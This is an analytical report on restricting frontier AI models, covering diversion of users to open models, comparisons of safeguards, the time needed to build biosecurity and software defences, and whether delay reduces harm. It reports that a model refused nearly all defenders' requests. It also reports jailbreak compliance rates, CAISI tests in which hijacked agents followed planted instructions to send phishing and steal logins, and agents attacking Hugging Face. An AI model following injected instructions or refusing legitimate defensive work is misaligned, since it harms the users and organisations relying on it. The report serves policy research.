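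Anthropic also planned to charge subscribers separately for Fable 5 from 8 July, but postponed this to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). Another new Anthropic model, Sonnet 5, had come out the day before Fable 5 returned. The 26.9 percent is also partly a quirk of the data, because more than a quarter of the group's credited pull requests in that period came from one developer, whose standard footer did not name a model.

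Developers often add filters, limits or higher prices when they lift a ban. These changes complicate later studies of diversion, because people who stay away afterwards may be avoiding the new conditions.

A permanent ban would be a better test of whether restrictions move users to other models for the long term. Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025, and many of them could switch to capable domestic models. But researchers would need to know which models those companies used before and after the ban, and neither GitHub's pull requests nor OpenRouter's totals record who owns the customer.

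### Defenders who meet refusals

Security workers have a stronger motive to switch than ordinary programmers, because their work resembles an attacker's. Someone investigating a break-in may need to give a model the intruder's code and ask what it does. In OpenAI's own test, the standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused almost all of a set of requests from defenders.

Restrictions on frontier models give users a motive to switch to open ones, but documented cases are much rarer than that motive would suggest. When OpenAI's agents attacked the AI hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder, which does not explain why. Hosted models may have refused to help, or the company may have preferred to keep details of the attack on its own machines. Hosting open models is also Hugging Face's business, so its staff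 may have used them anyway.

A defender who switches to a model that is easier to hijack gives attackers another way in. In 2025, CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, tested how easily outsiders could hijack AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. NIST reports that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

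### What is known about misusers

There is no causal estimate of how many misusers switch to open models when frontier models are restricted. The available figures come from public collections of models and software and show that misusers have alternatives.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A single model accounts for 20 million of those downloads, and one person or automated system can download a model many times. People also use these models for fiction, research and private conversation, so the total does not show how many people use them for crime.

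In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) found 1,643 public applications on GitHub that used or recommended such models. It classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Cybersecurity tools made up 16 percent of all the applications, and defenders refused by a hosted model might build such tools as readily as attackers.

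New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That growth came before the restrictions on Mythos Preview, so they cannot explain it, though ordinary refusals by hosted models may have contributed. 10a Labs found that the rise tracked improvements in ease of installation more closely than the number of models available. Small inconveniences therefore seem to deter many builders. This suggests that they also deter some would-be misusers, but the inconveniences are shrinking.

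Some serious attackers stay on hosted models despite the monitoring. The Chinese state-sponsored hackers whom Anthropic exposed in 2025 used Claude Code, although they could have downloaded an open model. They presumably thought the better tool was worth the risk of getting caught. Anthropic could investigate because the attack ran through its service. If a restriction leads such a group to run an open model on a private server, the developer can no longer see the group's activity, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

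Companies that host open models could produce better evidence by counting the accounts they ban for abuse before and after a closed-model service tightens its filters. They could then compare that change with the change on services that the tightening should not affect. This would miss people who run models privately, but it would show whether people who misuse hosted models respond to restrictions.

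### How the safeguards compare

NIST reports that in CAISI's 2025 tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. The requests covered topics such as phishing and malware, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

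The test covered particular models from 2025, and both sides have since released stronger ones. CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models, without any filters that DeepSeek might apply on its own service, so the test fairly reflects what a private user gets. A private user can also choose a copy from which somebody else has already removed the refusal training. The American models in the wider evaluation included gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI publishes, so the results do not simply compare open models with closed ones.

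More recent tests of hacking ability suggest that leading open models still rarely refuse. AISI reported that its July 2026 tests were "largely unimpeded by safeguards", although DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. Kimi K3's safeguards did not interfere with the UK AISI / CAISI test either.

The Kimi K3 testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so their test does not show how much better those safeguards were. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 5.5, the ordinary filters stopped every hacking attempt, which gives a rough idea of what such safeguards add. The gap in safeguards is probably large, but its size is uncertain because the tasks differed and Anthropic was testing its own product.

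### When would a restriction backfire?

Restricting a hosted model can increase total misuse even if most of the people shut out give up, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people would try to misuse the model if they had access, and 2 percent would succeed despite its safeguards, resulting in 20 successful misuses. If the developer shuts them all out, 700 might give up and 300 might switch to an open model, on which 10 percent succeed. That would result in 30 successful misuses, so the restriction would increase total misuse by half while eliminating it on the developer's own service.

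Write *h* for the success rate on the hosted model, *o* for the success rate on the open model and *s* for the share who switch. The restriction stops reducing misuse when

s × o = h, or s = h / o

In the example, that is 2 / 10, or 20 percent, so misuse falls if fewer than 200 of the 1,000 switch and rises if more do. The result depends heavily on the quality of the safeguards and of the open model, as these invented cases show.

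| Case | Success on hosted model | Success on open model | Successes without restriction | Successes if 30% switch | Share at which restriction stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards, capable open model | 2% | 10% | 20 | 30 | 20% |
| Poor safeguards, capable open model | 8% | 10% | 80 | 30 | 80% |
| Poor safeguards, weak open model | 8% | 2% | 80 | 6 | None; misuse falls even if everyone switches |

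Better safeguards on the hosted service make a restriction less useful, because there is less misuse left to prevent and the added misuse from users switching to open models can easily outweigh it. The last case resembles April 2026, when safeguards were weaker and open models were well behind. By October, Anthropic's filters had improved and GLM-5.3 was available, so the situation was closer to the first case. A restriction can therefore reduce misuse at first and increase it later, even if the developer doesn't change who has access.

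CAISI's percentages measure how often a model answers, and an answer from a weaker model may be useless. If they are treated as success rates anyway, the same calculation gives a threshold of 8 / 94, or about 9 percent. This shows only that a small amount of switching is enough to cancel the benefit if an open model is equally capable and refuses far less.

The threshold depends on how much damage each success does as well as on the number of successes. If each success with the hosted frontier model did three times as much damage as one with the open model, the threshold in the first case would rise from 20 to 60 percent. The formula also leaves out people who were already using open models, since a new restriction does not change what they do.

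### Reasons the effect may stay small

Many opportunists may never switch to open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, and considers highly motivated malicious actors the greater concern. Skill matters less, however, when users can find models whose safeguards others have already removed. In the 10a Labs figures, each original uncensored model had an average of 2.4 repackaged versions, many in formats suited to ordinary computers. Incentive still matters, since someone acting on impulse may not bother to look for an uncensored model.

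The models that opportunists can easily run are also much weaker than the restricted model. The most common uncensored models have between 3 and 8 billion weights, compared with about 750 billion for GLM-5.3. These small models may be good enough to write a convincing phishing message, in which case restricting a frontier model barely affects that kind of fraud. They are much less likely to complete an attack on a company's network. Open models usually trail frontier models by several months, which keeps their success rates low on the hardest tasks, but this lag protects less with each new open model.

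Vetted access can keep defenders on monitored services, where they get better models and are less exposed to hijacking. It lets a developer keep strict filters for the public without driving away as many people with a good reason to ask, though it does not change how many misusers switch. It works only if approval is quick and the filters loosen enough for approved users to do their work. An incident responder with an intruder in the network cannot wait two weeks for a decision and will use whatever model is available that day.

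## Which defences can be built in one or two years?

Open models came close to Claude Mythos Preview in under five months. Large companies could fix a lot of software in that time, but most physical and legal defences take longer. In May 2025, the US government ordered new rules on screening synthetic DNA purchases, which it issued 18 months later. They take full effect only in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. The vaccine alliance Gavi approved a stockpile of existing mpox vaccines in 2025 and launched it in August 2026, between 8 and 20 months later, according to allAfrica's *Global Initiative Launched to Improve Access to Mpox Vaccines* (2026). In late November 2026, six months into an international Ebola emergency, there was still no licensed vaccine for the strain responsible, according to *Kenya nears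 Ebola-free status as vaccine deal targets Bundibugyo strain* (2026) in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

The table compares the time needed to build seven defences with windows of different lengths. The times for DNA screening and vaccines come from recent experience. The rest are judgements based on the steps involved, with the mpox stockpile as a rough guide for protective equipment.

| Defence | Time needed | Status in late 2026 | Four months | One year | Two years |
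|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolating or replacing old control equipment | Days to months to isolate one site; years to replace an industry's equipment | Some equipment in use has no patches | Starts isolation | Completes isolation at well-staffed sites | Replaces some equipment |
| Updating medical devices | Weeks to months per supported device | Varies by manufacturer and hospital | Completes urgent fixes | Completes many updates | Replaces some unsupported devices |
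| Moving code to memory-safe languages | Months for a small component; years for a large program | Under way in some projects | Starts it | Completes small components | Large programs remain unfinished |
| Screening DNA orders | US rule: 18 months to write, 11 more to full effect (NTI) | Rule covers federally funded buyers | Makes little difference without a law | Completes a rule already written | Could complete a national law |
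| Stockpiling protective equipment | Mpox vaccine stockpile: 8 to 20 months (allAfrica) | Varies by country | Starts it | Could complete a modest stock | Could complete a larger one |
| Disease surveillance | Weeks to improve forecasts; years to build laboratories | New forecasting projects for the Ebola outbreak | Improves use of existing data | Adds some testing capacity | Extends coverage |
| Developing a vaccine | Goal: 100 days; Ebola strain still unlicensed after six months (The Standard) | Candidates in development and trials | Reaches early trials | May complete a vaccine | Worldwide supply may remain incomplete |

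### Equipment that cannot take a quick patch

Some of the industrial control equipment that opens valves, runs pumps and keeps food cold is so old that no patches exist for it. Owners can disconnect this equipment from outside networks or replace it. Disconnecting it may take only days once staff know what connects to what, but finding that out can take much longer. Replacing it requires money, parts and a planned shutdown, and a water company can't shut down all its pumps at once.

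A frontier model could help staff list their equipment, read old manuals and plan safer connections, but someone still has to install the new controllers. Attacks on such equipment can already be cheap, as Claroty's test on supermarket cooling systems showed.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* argues that Mythos, used without special preparation, is probably least able to find or exploit flaws in control systems, medical devices and older embedded computers. Models work best on software like the code they were trained on, which is mostly widely used open-source code. This gives old equipment some protection from novices, but its defenders also gain less from early access. An attacker who knows the equipment could supply the expertise that the model lacks. The essay therefore recommends giving access to control engineers and medical device specialists, which may help this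 equipment more than keeping access limited to the same large software firms for a few more months.

Hospitals usually depend on the manufacturer to update a medical device. The manufacturer has to check that the new software does not endanger patients, and the hospital has to install it without interrupting treatment. An AI model can speed up writing and testing the code, but it can't help much if the manufacturer no longer supports the device. The hospital then has to isolate or replace it.

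Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent many errors in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Moving code to them removes a whole class of flaws at once, so the protection should also hold against later models. Such languages do not prevent other mistakes, such as a missing permission check. Models can translate much of the code, but people have to confirm that the new program behaves like the old one. Volunteers who could not keep up with Glasswing's reports would also struggle to review a complete rewrite.

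### Why a vaccine takes longer than a patch

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers at once, but a vaccine needs trials, factories, transport and someone to give each dose. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from an American think tank, predicts that defences such as vaccines, antibody drugs and protective equipment will take years to develop and distribute, even with AI. COVID-19 vaccines had the fastest rollout in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage.

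The 100 Days Mission aims to develop safe and effective vaccines within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat, according to *Strengthening Africa's Outbreak-Ready Evidence Generation Capabilities* (2026) by the vaccine funder CEPI. CEPI had to work towards this goal in an emergency in 2026, when the Bundibugyo strain of Ebola spread through the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The response to the Bundibugyo outbreak was much faster than the response to the West African epidemic of 2014–16. Lurie and Kelland (2026) report in *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency 12 days after receiving the first reports, compared with 138 days in the West African epidemic. CEPI issued vaccine contracts within two weeks, and researchers gave the first volunteers an experimental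 vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. But the vaccine was still in Phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety in small groups, and the outbreak was still growing.

By 13 September, the country had reported more than 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). The vaccine developer IAVI (2026) put the total at 4,887 on 25 October, and by late November it was above 5,700. Developers had a head start because a vaccine against Ebola's Zaire strain already existed. One of IAVI's partners is adapting a process for manufacturing that vaccine to make the new one. A vaccine would probably take longer to develop if none existed for a closely related pathogen.

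Money can bring some steps forward. India's Serum Institute made the active ingredient for more than half a million doses before anyone knew whether its vaccine worked. Gavi agreed to buy up to 1.5 million doses if trials succeed, regulators approve the vaccine and the WHO recommends it. A frontier model could help design a candidate vaccine or draft documents for regulators, but it can't make volunteers develop immunity sooner.

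Health agencies can complete other steps before an outbreak. CEPI is spending up to an additional $8.2 million on a West African network of trial sites that keep staff and equipment ready. These sites can test vaccines against whatever disease appears next, so CEPI can prepare them without knowing exactly which disease that will be.

Surveillance can limit an outbreak even without a vaccine. Kenya, which screened arrivals and traced patients' contacts, had nine confirmed Ebola cases from one imported infection and no new infections between 19 October and late November. An airborne disease would be harder to contain this way. CEPI is giving $3.9 million to three projects that combine case reports, genetic data and population movements into forecasts. AI could plausibly speed up this work, provided clinics collect the data.

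Protective equipment can also work before a vaccine exists. A respirator does not need a new clinical trial for every disease, so a government might build a stock faster than Gavi built its vaccine stockpile. But factories can't supply every country at once in an emergency, so governments have to order beforehand. The main constraints are money and manufacturing, and a better language model does little to ease either.

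### How much mid-2025 models helped novices

How urgent these defences are depends partly on how much AI helps an untrained person make a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this between June and August 2025. The trial used models from that time, which were well behind the best available by late 2026.

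The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and the other 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, participants tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus used in gene therapy. The three tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave the participants protocols or technical help.

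| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant; the difference in the main outcome, shown in the first row, was not. People with AI also completed cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them got through 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a more than twofold improvement.

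The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But an attacker might have better models, more time or more skill at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

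The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Newer models may help more by giving more accurate sequences, but handling cells still takes practice. The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most novices into competent virologists in 2025, but it doesn't show whether that was still true by the end of 2026.

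### GPT-Rosalind and the limits of early access

Developers also restrict models made for biology. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for biology and drug discovery that the company released on 16 April to approved business customers in the United States. These customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, guard against misuse and limit access to approved users. The drug companies Amgen and Moderna were among the first customers.

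In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 types of research task. Its most notable gain was in designing DNA and choosing enzymes for assembly, the kind of work on which the models in the Hong trial had made many mistakes. OpenAI later added the abilities of GPT-5.5 (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, 2026). On 11 September it opened access to eligible organisations worldwide, but kept the vetting.

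American customers thus had the model almost five months before others, about as long as Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview before GLM-5.3. But a drug company can't fix a weakness in the human body in that time. OpenAI puts the usual time from finding a drug target to American approval at 10 to 15 years and expects the model to help mainly with the early stages. Vetting may still reduce misuse, provided those shut out have no equally good substitute.

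### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who downloads an open model still needs physical materials to make a pathogen. IFP considers synthetic DNA the best place to intervene, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and an order shows what the customer wants and who they are. A supplier that screens orders can refuse a dangerous one whichever model the customer used, so screening remains useful after a restriction on a model expires.

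The American policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding at once and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

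Private laboratories, companies and individuals without federal funding are exempt. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier. Until then, a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 percent screen and each catches nine in ten dangerous orders, someone who orders a dangerous sequence from a randomly chosen supplier has a 72 percent chance (0.8 × 0.9) of being caught on the first order. If 20 percent screen, the chance is 18 percent.

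Someone who knows which suppliers don't screen can avoid this risk entirely. IFP therefore opposes public lists of the suppliers that do screen. The American policy makes this hard to keep secret, because federally funded buyers have to know which suppliers have a certificate. A law covering the whole market would reduce this problem, since an attacker would have to assume that any American supplier might screen.

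Worldwide coverage is much further off. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers can be publicly identified as screening, though others may screen without saying so. IFP counts only about 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, about 70 percent of them in the United States, China and the European Union, so laws in a few places could cover most of that market. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American requirements may also spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want American customers. IFP knows of a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool for this reason.

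Law is a bigger obstacle than technology here. Free tools can already check sequences, and AI can reduce the labour of checking customers. In one study that IFP cites, AI assistance cut the cost per customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. But a supplier that does these checks still bears the cost, while everybody else shares the benefit.

A government that finishes its screening rules in two years will have to keep updating them, because the technology is changing. Writing for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) explain in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that researchers can now assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA, so screening gene-length orders is not enough by itself. They also warn that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate. As far as they know, nobody works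 full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### Earlier warnings, used and unused

The warning about synthetic DNA came in 2002, long before today's AI models, when microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) dates the first American guidance on screening, which was voluntary, to 2010, eight years later. Many leading suppliers began to screen, but others had no obligation to do so.

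Concern about AI then helped to produce a stronger measure. The *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), issued by the White House science office (OSTP) under President Biden's executive order on AI, made screening by suppliers a condition of federal research funding. In May 2025, a new executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came 15 months late.

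Suppliers spent part of that time unsure what to do. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported on 2 October that a stricter standard was due to begin on 13 October, but that the government had not issued the promised guidance. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, 25 years after the poliovirus experiment, and none of that delay came from building a factory or running a clinical trial.

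Screening is not yet compulsory for everyone, despite demonstrations of what AI can do. In 2025, researchers used an AI model to design working viruses that infect bacteria. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in signing FAI's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). By mid-November, both bills were still pending. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a separate policy on high-risk biological research that adds monitoring. Monitoring can give another warning but does not protect anyone by itself.

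Defenders have responded faster when AI has found a specific software flaw. In October 2026, for example, PHP's maintainers knew exactly what to repair and did not need a new law. Policy on the wider threat was less consistent, as the proposed cut to the federal cybersecurity agency's budget showed.

This record somewhat supports the view that a warning matters more than a restriction. Toner's adaptation buffer can begin as soon as people foresee a capability. Governments could have started requiring DNA screening, buying respirators and preparing trial sites years before anyone withheld GPT-Rosalind, because none of these steps requires a restricted model. Four more months of restriction would add little to that time.

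The argument is weaker for unknown software flaws. Mozilla could have learned from a forecast that better attacks were coming, but not which flaws in Firefox to fix. Its engineers needed a capable model to find them, and a restriction gave them time to use it before attackers had one as good.

People also act on some warnings more readily than others. Researchers had warned about AI-assisted hacking for years, but IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell project and OpenAI's programme for essential services both came after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The timing does not prove that the announcement caused either investment. A developer that withholds a valuable product gives up sales, which can make its warning more credible unless people suspect that the restriction is a form of advertising.

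## Does a delay reduce harm or only move it later?

Restricted capabilities usually reach everyone eventually, so a restriction may delay the harm without reducing it.

### The case that delay only shifts the harm

*AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes leading companies building dangerously capable models within a few years. A forum post criticises *AI 2027* and similar forecasts for neglecting open models, which trail by only about a year. In the comments, the post's author asks Kokotajlo how a rogue AI can be "incredibly scary in 2027 and not even worthy of mention in 2028", when anyone could run an equally capable one without safeguards. The author wants forecasters to take open models seriously and is not arguing against restrictions. But the question applies to any restriction, because a capability that is too dangerous to release this year may be no less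 dangerous when people can download it next year.

An older argument about software security challenges the usual answer that defenders can use the delay to prepare. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla asked whether finding and fixing flaws reduced attacks at all. If a program has a practically endless supply of flaws, attackers have plenty left however many the defenders fix. He concluded that without a measurable improvement in software there was "no reason to believe" that disclosing flaws lowered the cost of break-ins. He was writing about human researchers, but his argument, combined with the argument that attackers will get the tool anyway, makes the strongest case that a delay only moves harm later, because the defenders' work in the meantime has not made the tool less useful to attackers.

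Kokotajlo replied that he expected far more capable systems to be in use by the time a minor laboratory published the equivalent of a year-old frontier model. He thought those systems would probably detect a terrorist group building a bioweapon and, if they missed it, could work out how to limit the damage. He said he was not confident in this. His argument also depends on defenders having and using those systems, which many hospitals and utilities could not do in 2026.

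### What brings the harm to an end

Whether delay reduces harm depends on how the harm arises. The numbers in the following two examples are invented.

Suppose fraudsters would steal $100 million a year with a new AI tool. Over the next ten years, they would steal $1 billion if the tool spreads today and $900 million if a restriction holds it back for a year. The delay saves $100 million even if nobody uses the year to prepare. It does not add fraud in the eleventh year, because the fraudsters would have been stealing then anyway.

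In general, if harm runs at a yearly rate *h* from a start date *s* to an end date *e*, the total is

H = h × (e − s)

Delaying a capability by some number of years prevents that many years of harm if the harm still ends when it would have without the delay. If the end date moves later by the same amount, the delay prevents none. For example, payment fraud might continue until banks replace a vulnerable system. If they replace it on a fixed schedule, the end date stays the same and a delay shortens the period of fraud. If they begin work only after the first wave of fraud, the fraud lasts as long as the work takes, so a delay only postpones it.

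With software flaws, by contrast, a delay may reduce harm only if defenders use the time to fix them. Suppose a new model could find 100 flaws in a program, and attackers who obtain the model exploit 20 percent of those still unfixed. If nobody fixes any, attackers exploit 20 flaws whether they get the model today or in a year. If defenders fix 40 first, attackers exploit 12 of the remaining 60.

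The result also depends on which flaws defenders fix and on how attackers search.

| What defenders fix first | Flaws left | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 20 |
| 40 chosen at random | 60 | 12 |
| 40, including all 20 that attackers would have exploited | 60 | 0 |
| 40, none of which attackers would have exploited | 60 | 20 |
| 40 chosen at random, but attackers search until they have 20 | 60 | 20 |

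The last row is closest to Rescorla's worry. If attackers need only a certain number of flaws and can keep looking until they find them, defenders have to fix more than 80 flaws before the fixes make any difference.

Would-be attackers can also accumulate during a delay. Kokotajlo said he would worry much more about open models if, for example, ten groups wanted to build a dangerous virus and lacked only the expertise. Such groups could wait for a restriction to end, so delay alone would prevent only the attempts of those that gave up or got caught in the meantime. But if groups form and dissolve all the time, each year of delay permanently prevents some attempts.

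Delaying harm without reducing it still has value to people who count future harm as less bad than present harm. At the standard discount rates Rescorla cites, 3 to 12 percent a year, delaying the exploitation of 20 equally harmful flaws by a year is worth as much as preventing the exploitation of 0.6 to 2.4 of them. By comparison, fixing 40 flaws at random prevents the exploitation of eight.

### Can defenders run down the stock of flaws?

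If a program's flaws are running out, people should find fewer of them as it ages. Rescorla used a public database to look for this decline in four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no clear sign of it in any of them. He then pooled 1,391 flaws from many programs in a way that he knew would exaggerate the decline. Even so, the fastest rate he could get halved the number of remaining flaws only every 2.5 years. At that rate, researchers would find about 11 percent of a program's flaws in five months, which is roughly the head start that Glasswing's first partners had over users of GLM-5.3.

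The database was often wrong about when a flaw had entered a program. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracing each flaw through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. They followed the flaws already present in a May 1998 version for seven and a half years. People reported 58 of these flaws in the first half of that period and 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that about 68 percent of the original flaws had been found by the end.

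This is good evidence that determined developers can deplete a stock of old flaws, but they did it slowly, with the median flaw surviving for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so part of the decline may reflect waning interest. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of fixes to Mozilla's software and the Tomcat web server changed in proportion to the number of people committing them.

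Longer records show the same depletion of old flaws, but developers keep adding new ones. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD to 2020 and added nine years of data on Firefox. Fewer flaws remained in both programs over time, but recent developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones. A study covering Chromium and Linux, quoted in Dana's 2024 mailing-list post *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, also found no evidence that developers were introducing significantly fewer flaws over time.

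### How often do two people find the same flaw?

A repair prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), a study for the think tank RAND, measured how often outsiders independently discovered and disclosed flaws that one group had kept secret.

Outsiders rarely found the same flaws as the group. CyberScoop reports that they had found 0.87 percent of the group's flaws after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent after 14 years. The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter stayed secret for less than 18 months and another quarter for a decade or more, according to The Intercept (2017). Severe flaws did not come to light any sooner than minor ones.

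If those rates applied to the 40 repaired flaws in the example, outsiders would have found only about two of them within a year and 16 within 14 years, so most of the repairs would have prevented nothing during those 14 years.

Other evidence suggests more overlap. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft had credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. For 14 of them (7.7 percent), someone else independently reported the same flaw while Microsoft was still preparing the patch, which usually took less than three months. That is several times RAND's 90-day rate, and the true figure could be higher if Microsoft did not credit every finder. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, who put the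 average life of a secret flaw at closer to one year.

The samples may explain much of the difference. Many people search Microsoft's products for flaws, while RAND relied on a single group's collection, which Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* describes as small and possibly unusual. RAND also counted only flaws that became public, so it would have missed any that an attacker found and kept secret.

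Ozment argues that searchers converge on the same flaws because they use similar tools, concentrate on the small part of a program that matters most for security, and start looking for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. Thor Lancelot Simon made a similar objection to Rescorla on a mailing list, where he said that in his experience experts tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question.

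### What changes when AI does the searching

AI models could make overlap much more common, because many people run the same few models on the same public code. AISLE, for instance, found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL before Anthropic reported it. More overlap makes repairs more valuable, as Rescorla's own condition shows. In his model, publicly fixing a newly found flaw reduces the expected damage only if

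p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. C_private is the damage attackers do while only they know about it, and C_public is the damage they do after the fix reveals it to everyone, while many users have yet to install the fix. With *p* at RAND's one-year rate of 5.7 percent, the fix is justified only if C_private is more than 16 times C_public. If AI raised *p* to 50 percent, C_private would only have to be greater than C_public.

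In Rescorla's inequality, the damage after publication is the same no matter when the fix appears. A restriction can reduce that damage for early fixes, because fewer attackers then have a tool that can turn a fix into an attack, as GLM-5.3 later did with Firefox. This makes early repairs more worthwhile, provided users install them before more attackers get such a tool.

AI also speeds up the search for flaws. If it made researchers ten times as fast, Rescorla's most favourable half-life for undiscovered flaws would fall from 2.5 years to three months, and they would find about 69 percent of a program's flaws in five months rather than 11 percent. But attackers can still use a flaw until it is fixed. Open-source maintainers could not fix flaws as fast as Anthropic reported them, so the number available to attackers fell much more slowly than the number still undiscovered.

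A stronger model may also find flaws that earlier models missed, so defenders could fix every flaw today's models can find and still face new ones next year. Even without a stronger model, defenders may miss some flaws. GLM-5.3 found an unpublished flaw in Firefox after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to repair it.

New code also adds flaws. Suppose defenders fix ten of the 100 flaws each month during a four-month delay, and attackers then exploit a fifth of those that remain. With no new flaws, 60 remain and attackers exploit 12. If programmers add five a month, 80 remain and attackers exploit 16. If they add ten a month, the repairs only offset the new flaws, and attackers exploit 20, as they would have without the delay. AI that lets programmers write twice as much code could raise the number of new flaws from five to ten a month even if each line were as safe as before.

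The rate of flaws in new code varies by project. Ozment and Schechter found about seven reported flaws per million new or changed lines in OpenBSD, while Shi and colleagues found almost ten times that density in Firefox. Ozment and Schechter found no clear relationship between the amount of new code in a release and its number of flaws, though they had data on only eight releases. Developers can also have a model check new code before they ship it. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues thought automated flaw-finding could ultimately favour defence, provided defenders patch flaws more effectively than attackers exploit them.

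### Could a delay make things worse?

Governments and companies may treat a restriction as the solution and stop preparing. The proposed cut to the American cybersecurity agency's budget may be a sign of this, though the Trump administration may have wanted the cut anyway. The large defensive programmes that followed the announcement of Mythos Preview are evidence against this. A developer can discourage complacency by saying when it expects others to catch up and the earliest date they plausibly could. GLM-5.3 came out well before the earliest date in Anthropic's June forecast.

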